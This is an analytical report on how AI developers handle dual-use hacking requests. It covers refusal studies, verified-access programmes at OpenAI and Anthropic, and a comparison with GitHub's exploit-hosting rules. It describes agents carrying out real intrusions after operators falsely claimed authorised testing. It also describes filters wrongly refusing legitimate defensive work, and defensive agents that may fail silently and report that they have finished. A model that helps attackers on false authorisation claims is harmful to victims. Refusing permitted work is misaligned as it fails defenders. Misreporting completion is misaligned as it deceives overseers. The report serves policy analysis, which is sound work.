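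Their case against deciding by topic relies on pairs of similar requests. In one pair, a user wants a script to start automatically when someone logs in to Windows, and another wants software to load whenever a particular Cisco network device starts. Three standard classifications of attack techniques put both in the same category, so a rule based on topic would treat them alike. But Windows administrators often need login scripts, and antivirus software would probably detect a malicious one. The Cisco request is rarer, takes more expertise and concerns a device with weaker detection.

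They also object to relying on stated intent because it is easy to fake and can distract a model from the request itself. They found that three leading models refused to help collect users' posts from a website that tried to prevent this, but agreed to search cloud storage for files of passwords, download them and delete the day's access logs. The second request sounded like system administration but would have done more damage if misused.

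OpenAI's rule on illicit intent only partly conflicts with this. A developer could judge the content first and still refuse someone who admits planning a crime. Ignoring the admission would make the ratings more consistent but would also discard useful evidence.

The framework is hard to apply. Linder and colleagues have no automatic way to assign the ratings, and their experts disagreed on whether one task needed apprentice or practitioner skills. They report only minor disagreement about offensive contribution, but Saebo and colleagues' experts found a similar judgement much harder. The five scales allow 1,600 combinations, so small disagreements could easily change an answer.

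The frequency rating penalises unusual but urgent work. An engineer responding to a break-in may need things nobody at the bank has asked for in years. Linder and colleagues recognise that many rare requests are legitimate, but they also treat rarity as a weak sign of malice. This brings guesses about intent back into a method meant to avoid them. They suggest using data on actual requests instead of experts' impressions.

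Rating requests separately also misses attacks split into innocent-looking parts, as in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Linder and colleagues therefore call their method necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to look for patterns across requests too.

The framework also cannot distinguish the hospital's tester from the criminal group if they send the same request, because both get the same five ratings. Linder and colleagues suggest verified access as a remedy, which OpenAI has since introduced with models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

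### Whether refusals prevent harm

A refusal prevents harm only if the person who asked meant to attack someone and then gave up, failed or lost valuable time. These researchers recorded how models responded to requests, but none of them followed people after a refusal, so they don't know whether refusals prevented harm.

Saebo and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker refused by a closed model could often turn to an open-weight model, since those rarely refused and completed most of the risky tasks. A closed model's refusal may still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run another model, and it may matter more for people attempting the hardest attacks, if the closed model is much better at them. The tests don't measure how many attackers fall into either group.

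OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Korean-language users who sought help developing malware. Many of their requests, such as those about browser extensions or cryptography, could have come from honest programmers. OpenAI disabled the accounts and found no evidence that the model had given the group capabilities beyond what was publicly available. If it gave them none, refusing those requests might have prevented very little, although the model could still have saved the group time.

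The harm from wrongful refusals is almost as poorly measured. Saebo and colleagues cite the case of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It switched to open-weight models in July 2026 after leading models refused to help it respond to a break-in. That is only one case, and the company found a substitute. The student competition offered a better opportunity to measure this harm, because each team received a score. The Scale AI researchers planned to compare those scores with the refusal rates each team encountered, but they reported no result.

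The refusal rates also don't measure how often ordinary users are refused. Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk questions, and real users surely ask them in different proportions. If a model refuses every malicious request and 1% of harmless ones, and harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one, it will refuse ten harmless requests for each malicious one.

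Developers could learn more by comparing what similar accounts do after a refusal and after an answer, including whether they rephrase the request, abandon the task or later appear in an investigation. They still could not track users who moved to another company's model.

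## Misuse by AI agents and the move to verified access, 2025 and 2026

In most of the refusal tests, researchers asked for an explanation or a piece of code that a person would still have had to use. In 2025, Anthropic found intruders whose AI agents were carrying out much of an attack themselves. The intruders had told the agents that the work was authorised security testing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began checking who their users were before allowing certain kinds of security work.

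### Attacks that agents carried out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for weak points, collected passwords, entered networks and helped decide which files to take. It also read the stolen financial records to work out ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it, so the extortion involved no ransomware that a malware rule could prohibit. The agent's standing instructions described this as network security testing under official support contracts.

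The same report described someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built it without Claude. OpenAI had found no new capability among the Korean-language malware developers it banned, so the benefit to attackers evidently varies a lot from case to case.

Anthropic's second report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive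 tests. The agent made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators still had to check its results.

Anthropic could see what the operators typed and what the agent did, which makes these reports good evidence about the false claims. They are weaker evidence about the damage, because the company saw the victims' networks only through the agent's activity. The November report also left out technical details, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would have let other defenders check its findings or search their own logs.

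Bastion Secure had used the same false claim on human recruits. A recruit could have asked to see the client's contract, but a model in a conversation has only the user's word. A model's developer that wants to know more has to find out before the conversation starts.

By late 2026 such attacks were no longer rare. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covered a warning on 24 November from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A developer has no account to check when an attacker uses an open model,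 and a resold account may have passed every check when its first owner opened it.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak at OpenAI

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on its own for hours or days. OpenAI's new filters were likely to interrupt honest security work, but users who proved their identity would be interrupted less often. Willison (2026), an independent developer, noted that proving identity meant sending a photo of a government identity document to the company Persona. Verified users still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

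In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for the most thoroughly vetted users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can check compiled programs for flaws or malicious behaviour without the source code. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access and said it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

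GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with two requests. The first was for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw. Without verified access, either a filter blocked the request or GPT-5.5 offered a version checker and detection rules instead. With verified access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and tested it on a practice server. The second request was to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 declined even with verified access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the program for the live attack and tested it on the practice server.

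Linder and colleagues thought some organisations might want this distinction between writing an exploit and using it. Neither request, as OpenAI published it, mentioned permission. The answers differed because of the model and what OpenAI already knew about the account.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with two levels called Blue and Red. The Stack reported that only members of Red would get the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model scored 95% on an internal test, while GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards completed only 1.5% of the requests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

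The first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in accepting more hacking requests, not in capability. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is much more capable. It built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same supporting software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI raised its rating of the danger from "High" to "Critical". Only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first, Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

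OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. User verification cannot keep the model within that scope. The hospital's tester may have permission to attack the mail server but not the patient records, and an agent that moves from one to the other commits an intrusion that nobody intended.

### Mythos and Anthropic's filters

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but initially released it only to a much smaller group through Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure widely used software. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described OpenAI's announcement, made a week later, as the response to Anthropic's.

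The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with live filters for hacking requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a guide from July, divides the blocked work into two categories:

- "Prohibited use" is almost always malicious. Anthropic's examples were writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, and no applicant could have these blocks lifted.
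- "High risk dual use" has legitimate defensive purposes, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing tools for attack. Anthropic blocked this by default, but professionals could apply for an exception through the Cyber Verification Program.

In October, Anthropic replaced the single exception with three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved to the highest. Anthropic also opened newer versions of Mythos to all three levels. As a result, by December an independent researcher with a paid account and an approved application could use a Mythos model, though Anthropic had first limited Mythos to selected partners.

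| Access in December 2026 | Who can apply | Main security work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | No application | Reviewing and patching code, threat modelling |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Sorting and checking reported flaws, malware analysis, detection rules, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, exploit development, vulnerability research |
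| Anthropic, standard | No application | Reviewing and patching code, sorting security alerts |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, malware analysis, detection rules, incident response |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests, exploit development, attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |

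The two companies now divide the work in nearly the same way. The bank's engineer fits the first verified level at either company, but the hospital's tester needs the second, which neither company offers to individuals.

OpenAI's lower access level, Blue, also reduces refusals only on some models. The updated Daybreak guide lists fewer refusals under Blue for GPT-6 Sol, but ordinary safeguards for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher can therefore prove her identity and still get no extra help from OpenAI's latest models. Anthropic offers the same set of models at each level and adjusts their filters.

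The researcher who found the mail-server flaw may also be worse off than she was in May, when OpenAI used a proof-of-concept exploit to illustrate its ordinary verified level. By November, its fuller overview listed proof-of-concept development under Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Blue still covers checking whether a patch works, but she might need the same exploit to do that.

For all users, Anthropic still bans the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Unlike the July guide, the current list does not name ransomware code or bulk data theft, but it is not exhaustive, and the general usage policy still applies.

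OpenAI requires members to accept a policy against compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of a system. Unlike GitHub's definition of technical harm, this clearly includes reading someone else's mail. The policy covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given, so it also applies to a tester who has a real contract but attacks a system that the contract leaves out.

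### What applicants have to prove

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a device that confirms each sign-in. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Organisations must supply their registration details.

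Anthropic publishes much more detail than OpenAI about the evidence for penetration testers. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw in the public catalogue. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
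- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and does not usually accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. That would make it harder for a front company like Bastion Secure to get verified access, but it also excludes an honest firm in its first year unless the firm already has a recognised credential.

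These checks show that the firm does penetration testing, but not that a particular client has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It does not ask testing firms for this confirmation, and an old, redacted contract cannot show which server a firm may attack today. Anthropic still relies largely on its customers' honesty about whether they have permission for each job, although it now knows whom to hold responsible.

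Anthropic's programme covers only a firm's own systems by default, so the hospital's tester needs further approval. To test a client's systems, the testing firm must register a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished results. OpenAI allows tests on any system the user has explicit permission to test, but the testing firm may not let the client use Daybreak. Security companies that want to build OpenAI's models into their products must go through a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes this programme, in which only the partners have direct access to the model and their customers benefit from its work.

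Open-source maintainers can also benefit from a restricted model without qualifying to use it, as long as OpenAI and its partners choose their project. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers from Trail of Bits, a security firm, using GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 projects. They found hundreds of problems and got dozens of patches accepted. The models also produced many false alarms, so the engineers checked every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

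### Monitoring and account security

OpenAI and Anthropic keep checking users after approving them. OpenAI uses automated filters to look for suspicious activity and warns that even Red members may get refusals. Members also have to turn on the looser safeguards, which are off by default. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag.

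This is awkward for penetration testers, whose conversations may describe holes that a client has not fixed. Some companies have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. In April, these customers were not eligible, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form. By December, organisations that already had an exemption for certain advanced models could join without giving it up, and Anthropic was preparing a system that would let others store the data in a cloud service they control. OpenAI lets some customers use GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary data retention, but only after they set up a separate safety check.

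Many of the other requirements concern stolen or shared accounts. OpenAI forbids members to resell or pass on access, and GPT-6 Cyber works only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to use company-controlled devices and carry out background checks. From 15 December 2026, it will also stop Defense customers from using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. The resale reported by Britain's cyber agency shows why these controls matter, since an identity check doesn't help if the customer can sell the password afterwards. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

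### Complaints, errors and rejections

Researchers ran into Anthropic's filters almost immediately. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Claude Code about new settings in git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. A filter blocked the request and referred him to the Cyber Verification Program. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that its writer was blocked while analysing a worm that attacked users of Claude Code. Two complaints don't show how often this happens, but the second concerned the same kind of work that the bank's engineer does.

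Anthropic replied in its July guide that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and to block some legitimate work even after approval. It was trying to reduce both kinds of error and offered a form for reports and appeals. By December, it was advising rejected applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

OpenAI gives rejected individuals less help. According to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In at least one case, OpenAI removed access from Blue members after finding a technical error in its own verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

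Waiting is also a problem for professionals. In December, Anthropic aimed to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand was making Red Team applicants wait longer. A team already dealing with an intrusion can't wait that long. Applicants who qualify for a lower level of access can use it while they wait.

Students under 18 cannot join Daybreak. Older students can apply for Blue if they have the paid plan and the security key, and universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations. But beginners who want to learn exploit development on their own cannot apply as individuals for the level that permits it. Testing firms need credentials or experienced staff to qualify for that level, and people usually gain those credentials and that experience by doing this kind of work. This problem never arose on code-hosting platforms, because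 anyone could download an exploit and practise on their own machine.

Access also depends on location. Daybreak is not available in every region. According to an October version of its guide, Anthropic considers a country's laws, the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An honest security firm may therefore be refused because of its country, whatever certificates it holds. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and says it is working to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. By June, OpenAI had arranged access with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

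There is a good argument for these limits, because a government that takes over a firm's account could use it against the people the firm was protecting. But they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of objective criteria. Under its November rules, OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours established companies and leaves much to judgement. In June, OpenAI wrote that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Five months later it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers, presumably because it thought a wider release too dangerous.

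OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to help smaller defenders afford the programme. According to *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, the money is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, charities and other non-profits, and open-source maintainers. The subsidies do not help people who fail the eligibility rules.

It is impossible to tell how well either company makes these decisions, because neither company's guide gives the number of applicants, the share rejected, the results of appeals or the number of approved members who later misused their access. Anthropic does publish appeal figures for banned accounts. OpenAI mentioned "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but it was describing an expansion under way, not counting approvals.

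### The pause and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 30 November, Anthropic reportedly went beyond filters and verification by pausing the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. The pause does not withdraw the models that people already use.

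Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. That describes a model running on the developer's own computers reasonably well. Developers of open-weight models, however, lose control of each copy once someone downloads it, so they have to make most of their decisions before release.

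The Chinese company Moonshot tried to deal with this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

The filtering raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, which may hinder an attacker who needs many steps to succeed in a row. But general progress between the two models added far more hacking ability than the filtering took away. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what Moonshot removed, since finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding how software works.

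Removing the material also treats all users alike. Moonshot cannot restore the missing knowledge for the bank's engineer alone, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can change the filters on her account. But she does not have to prove anything to use Moonshot's model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a penetration tester still waiting for Red Team Access could have downloaded them that day.

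## Which platform rules suit language models

A penetration tester who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a file that anyone can take and use unsupervised, much like the files GitHub has always offered. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own computers and answer each request separately, so rules written for hosted files may not suit those models. The judgments below about those rules are the author's own unless attributed to someone else.

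### Five requests about one flaw

Suppose it is July in the mail-server example, when the patch and the researcher's PoC are both public but thousands of organisations haven't updated. A model receives five requests:

1. Explain how the patched flaw works.
2. Write a detection rule for attacks that use it.
3. Demonstrate the flaw on a server in the user's own lab.
4. Adapt the demonstration to a named organisation's server.
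5. Run it against that organisation's live address.

An honest user could make any of them. The bank's engineer needs the first two, and the hospital's tester may need all five.

In 2026, Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to general release and published a list of what the model's filters should and should not block. Anthropic classes questions about historical vulnerabilities, threat hunting and setting up intrusion-detection systems as benign, which covers the first two requests. It classes exploit development, penetration testing and breaking into systems as high-risk dual use, so the filters should block the other three. Anthropic says that honest and harmful work in this category differ only in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and it expects to block the work until it can limit access to people it trusts.

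OpenAI's example from May made finer distinctions. Verified users could get a tested exploit, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would write the program for a live address. OpenAI's usage policies, as quoted by the company-policy archive ConductAtlas (2026), support penetration testing but warn that the same help could compromise systems "without appropriate authorization".

GitHub would host a file that answered any of the first three requests. A file for the fourth might break GitHub's rule, since Hanley's example of a violation was a project to deliver malware to a particular victim's systems. The fifth request is for an action, which no file can supply. GitHub and the model developers therefore agree about explanations and detection rules but disagree about demonstrations.

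GitHub judges a finished file, whereas a language model may write new code, tailor it to one target and run it, all in private and often for someone the model's developer knows little about. But the developer can usually see the whole conversation and the account's later activity, while GitHub can't see what happens to a file after someone downloads it.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on borrowed rules

AI researchers have borrowed disclosure rules from computer security before. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, rebuilt the model to show that an attacker could too. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several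 months with the month or so that security researchers often wait before publishing a flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that conclusions about software flaws also hold for AI. Whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more depends, in their framework, on several conditions:

- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession
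- whether attackers are able to use it
- whether defenders already had it
- whether an effective defence exists, and what it costs to spread

Software usually does well on these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Locks do much worse. For example, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

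Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembles locks more than software, because people can misuse it to exploit social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

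That conclusion doesn't apply directly to hacking requests. When a model writes an exploit, the flaw is still in software that the vendor can patch, so someone who favours GitHub's approach could argue that this is the one part of AI where the old rules should fit. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to let Fable 5 look for ordinary vulnerabilities, citing the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

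But the framework gives another reason for caution. Publishing an exploit helps defenders because it reaches many of them. The vendor can write a patch, engineers can write detection rules, and administrators may hurry to install the patch. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* relies on this too when it justifies hosting dual-use content by the educational value of its "publication and distribution". A model's private answer reaches only the person who asked. If the criminal group gets an exploit this way, the vendor learns nothing and the bank's engineer has no file to study. Anthropic's argument supports finding flaws, because a finder can report them, but it gives much less support for writing exploits on request.

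Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who benefit most from publication because they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Ready-made exploit code brings less skilled people into this group. A model probably brings in people with even less skill, because it can explain the code, correct its errors and run it.

### When "already public" is a good reason

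Developers and users often defend an answer by pointing out that anyone could look it up. This is a strong defence of answering the first request, because the vendor's advisory, the patch and the researcher's proof of concept are all online. One more explanation gives an attacker little, but it may help a student or an administrator understand the flaw better.

Linder and colleagues also allow that answers requiring little expertise may add nothing to what an internet search provides. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, an earlier essay from the company where most of them work, suggests a rough threshold. It describes the added risk as low for techniques a student might learn in an undergraduate degree, and recommends some form of verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of complexity.

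What counts as public changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, uses the Log4Shell flaw as an example. A jailbroken model that revealed the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have given attackers something new. The same discovery scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A language model may add nothing by finding Log4Shell, which is already public, but still help someone use it. The public proof of concept (PoC) for the mail server opens one test mailbox. Adapting it to a named organisation may require working out which version the organisation runs, how its staff have configured it and what to change in the code. That work won't be public if nobody has done it yet. In a test by Saebo and colleagues, AI agents turned most of the unfinished PoCs they received into working exploits,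 supplying what the published files lacked.

Combining public material can also produce something new. Jang's exploit joined two of the four Exchange flaws, and a reader with separate descriptions of both would still have had to connect them. The defence fails completely for the fifth request, because a break-in is an act rather than information someone could look up.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject another version of the argument, that researchers may as well publish something because another group soon will. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Applied to models, this means that one developer's model shouldn't answer a request merely because a rival's might. But if criminals have already downloaded an open-weight model that can do the work, attackers already have that capability, and a developer has to take it into account.

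Anthropic's rule for vulnerability finding doesn't separate these two cases. Fable 5's filters aim to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. This is reasonable for a single model, since blocking what everyone else offers would mainly inconvenience defenders. But if every developer adopted this rule, each permissive release would give the others a reason to permit more, whether or not attackers already had the ability.

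### Rules about what the answer does

GitHub's most useful rule for a model developer is to judge whether something supports an attack, whatever its topic. All five requests concern the same flaw, so a rule based on topic would have to allow or refuse all of them. YouTube's ban on hacking lessons and the word-based refusals students met in the defence competition show the effects of failing to distinguish between such requests.

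GitHub's rule needs one change to suit language models. GitHub's test applies once an attack is already causing harm, and GitHub can wait until then because it can still restrict the file. By the time a model's answer causes harm, the user already has it. The model's developer should instead ask whether the answer includes work specific to attacking a system that the user has shown no right to attack. This test would allow the lab demonstration but not the adapted version.

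Context helps in applying such a test. GitHub now has a rule on projects built to misuse language models and similar tools. It covers sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and sexual images of people made without their consent. Reviewers applying it are supposed to consider how a project is configured and marketed. For a model developer, the equivalent context is the conversation. A request for a lab demonstration looks more suspicious if the user spent the previous hour asking about a particular hospital's defences.

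Those two requests sometimes differ very little. The researcher's PoC needs only a new server and mailbox, so anyone who gets a similar demonstration already has most of the adapted attack. A developer can reduce this problem by having the model give a partial answer, such as a test that shows whether the flaw is present without opening any mail, whereas GitHub has to accept or restrict a file as its author wrote it.

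GitHub is also stricter about npm, where code runs, than about project pages, where people read it. Agents need a similar distinction, but a rule based only on whether code is read or run would give the wrong answer to two of the five requests. It would let a model write an attack on a named organisation, because the result is only text, and stop an agent from running a demonstration in the user's own lab, where it can't harm anyone else.

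The reason for the npm rule applies to language models better than its wording does. GitHub is strict about npm packages because they may run on the machines of people who never chose to take part in research. The owner of a live address is in the same position unless they have agreed to a test. A developer should therefore be strictest when an agent would act on someone else's system, and fairly relaxed about systems that clearly exist for practice, as Jones and colleagues also propose. An agent that runs an attack also contributes more than the final step, because it can see why an attempt failed, change the code and try again.

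Platforms have disagreed about how much patch status should matter. GitHub's March 2021 removal depended on how recently the flaw had become public, but its current guidance allows exploits even for unpatched flaws. Irregular describes a reasonable policy for models as one that forbids writing exploit scripts for flaws published in the past few days but allows it for older flaws that most systems should have patched. Such a policy would be easier for a model developer to apply than for a code host, because the developer can change the model's answers from one week to the next without removing anyone's work.

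The age of a flaw is still a poor guide to who needs the exploit. The hospital's tester most needs a demonstration in the first days after a patch is released, when the hospital has to decide whether to interrupt its mail service to install it. Old flaws are also dangerous. VulnCheck found that attackers sometimes first use a flaw more than a year after its publication. A model could reasonably delay a lab demonstration for an unknown user based on patch status, but an old patch should never make it acceptable to attack someone else's server.

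### Rules about the person asking

GitHub presumes that people who post security research mean well. Whether a model developer should presume the same depends on how many requests come from attackers and how much an answer would help them. Let p be the share of a certain kind of request that comes from attackers, B the average benefit of helping an honest user, and H the average extra harm from helping an attacker. Answering everyone does more good than harm if

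(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B / (B + H).

If H is nine times B, the developer should answer as long as attackers send fewer than 10% of the requests. If H is 99 times B, the limit falls to 1%. For an explanation of the patched flaw, H is close to zero because the attacker can read about it elsewhere, so the presumption is safe for almost any share of attackers. For a live attack, H could include the harm from an entire intrusion.

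GitHub's position is more favourable if a public file helps other people on balance. Call that benefit R. GitHub gets it even when the author is malicious, so its condition becomes

p < (B + R) / (B + H).

If H is again nine times B and R equals B, GitHub can tolerate 20% malicious authors instead of 10%. A private answer has no R. These figures are invented, nobody has measured p, and the evidence on public exploits doesn't settle whether R is positive. But the formula shows how the same presumption can be right for a host and wrong for a model developer, even if both receive the same mix of people. That mix may change, since attackers will prefer a model with a reputation for answering.

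The presumption of good purpose therefore suits explanations and detection rules, and perhaps lab demonstrations of older flaws, but not adapted and live attacks. In 2025, Anthropic's agents worked on real intrusions because their operators said the targets had authorised the tests, and this presumption would have led to the same result.

Optional labels for harmful content don't suit language models. GitHub recommends them partly so that visitors know what they are looking at, but a model's private answer has one reader, who already knows what they requested. A label is also no better evidence of purpose than a user's claim to be doing authorised work. Still, a developer shouldn't count such a claim against the user. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused students more often when the students mentioned their authorisation, which punishes people for volunteering relevant information.

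*Defensive Refusal Bias* points out that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role, and calls for models to consider it. For that to work, the evidence would have to come from outside the conversation. For example, the hospital itself could confirm the systems and dates of the test in a record that the developer attaches to the tester's account. The agent could then check each address against the record before acting. This would be a burden for small clients, but they already have to agree on a test's scope with the firm they hire.

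GitHub prefers putting content behind a login to removing it, and in principle the same approach suits language models. Irregular lists several responses between allowing and refusing a request, including answering while monitoring the user and answering after verification. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's critical hacking ability, and the following Monday it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less, to vetted users only.

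Anyone can open a GitHub account, so GitHub's login wall mainly stops attackers' software from fetching a file. Verified access is meant to keep out the attackers themselves, which lowers p, but it requires much more paperwork and waiting from honest users. A developer shouldn't require it of someone who wants an explanation or a detection rule. Proof of identity seems enough for a lab demonstration, but adapting or running an attack should also require proof of permission for that job.

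A developer can also use an account's history, which a host mostly can't do. Irregular contrasts a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques with a long-term user who has an established record of defensive research. That history is useful evidence, but it stops being reliable if someone sells or steals the account.

### Restriction, appeal and independence

When GitHub restricts dual-use content, it restricts one instance and leaves other copies up. This has no literal equivalent for a language model, because a filter that blocks lab demonstrations blocks them for every unverified user at once, and an answer the model never wrote has no copies elsewhere.

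Anthropic deliberately blocks more than it considers dangerous. Its filters have a "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it acknowledges that the filters block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some harmless ones. A good reason to err in this direction is that a developer can't take an answer back. But the filters also block requests from people Anthropic would prefer to help, and nobody outside the company can see how many people this affects.

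Developers can still keep restrictions narrow in other ways, such as by stopping one request without suspending the account, or by giving the defensive part of an answer and withholding the rest. Access programmes aren't always this narrow. If an organisation exceeds its permitted number of users under Anthropic's Red Team or Specialized Access, Anthropic cuts off every workspace in the programme, including those of colleagues who followed the rules, until the number is back within the limit. Anthropic also intends its restriction on Fable 5's high-risk work to be temporary, but it gave only a condition for lifting it, not a date.

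Rules on notice and appeal apply fully to language models, and they matter more there than on GitHub. When GitHub removed Jang's exploit, other researchers noticed and argued about it in public. Nobody else sees a model's refusal in a private conversation, and without an explanation the user may not know whether the model, a filter or a technical fault stopped the work.

Anthropic does fairly well here. The message Helton received when he was blocked named the policy behind the block, and he got approval a few days after applying. In an e-mail to a customer, Anthropic (2026) offered a separate form for contesting a single block and promised to review the details. This form is closer to GitHub's appeal process than a new application is, because the user can dispute the decision itself.

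Neither route helps with urgent work. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that a defensive agent may instead fail silently, leave a system exposed and report that it has finished. A refusal should therefore reach whoever is responsible for the agent, as well as the agent itself.

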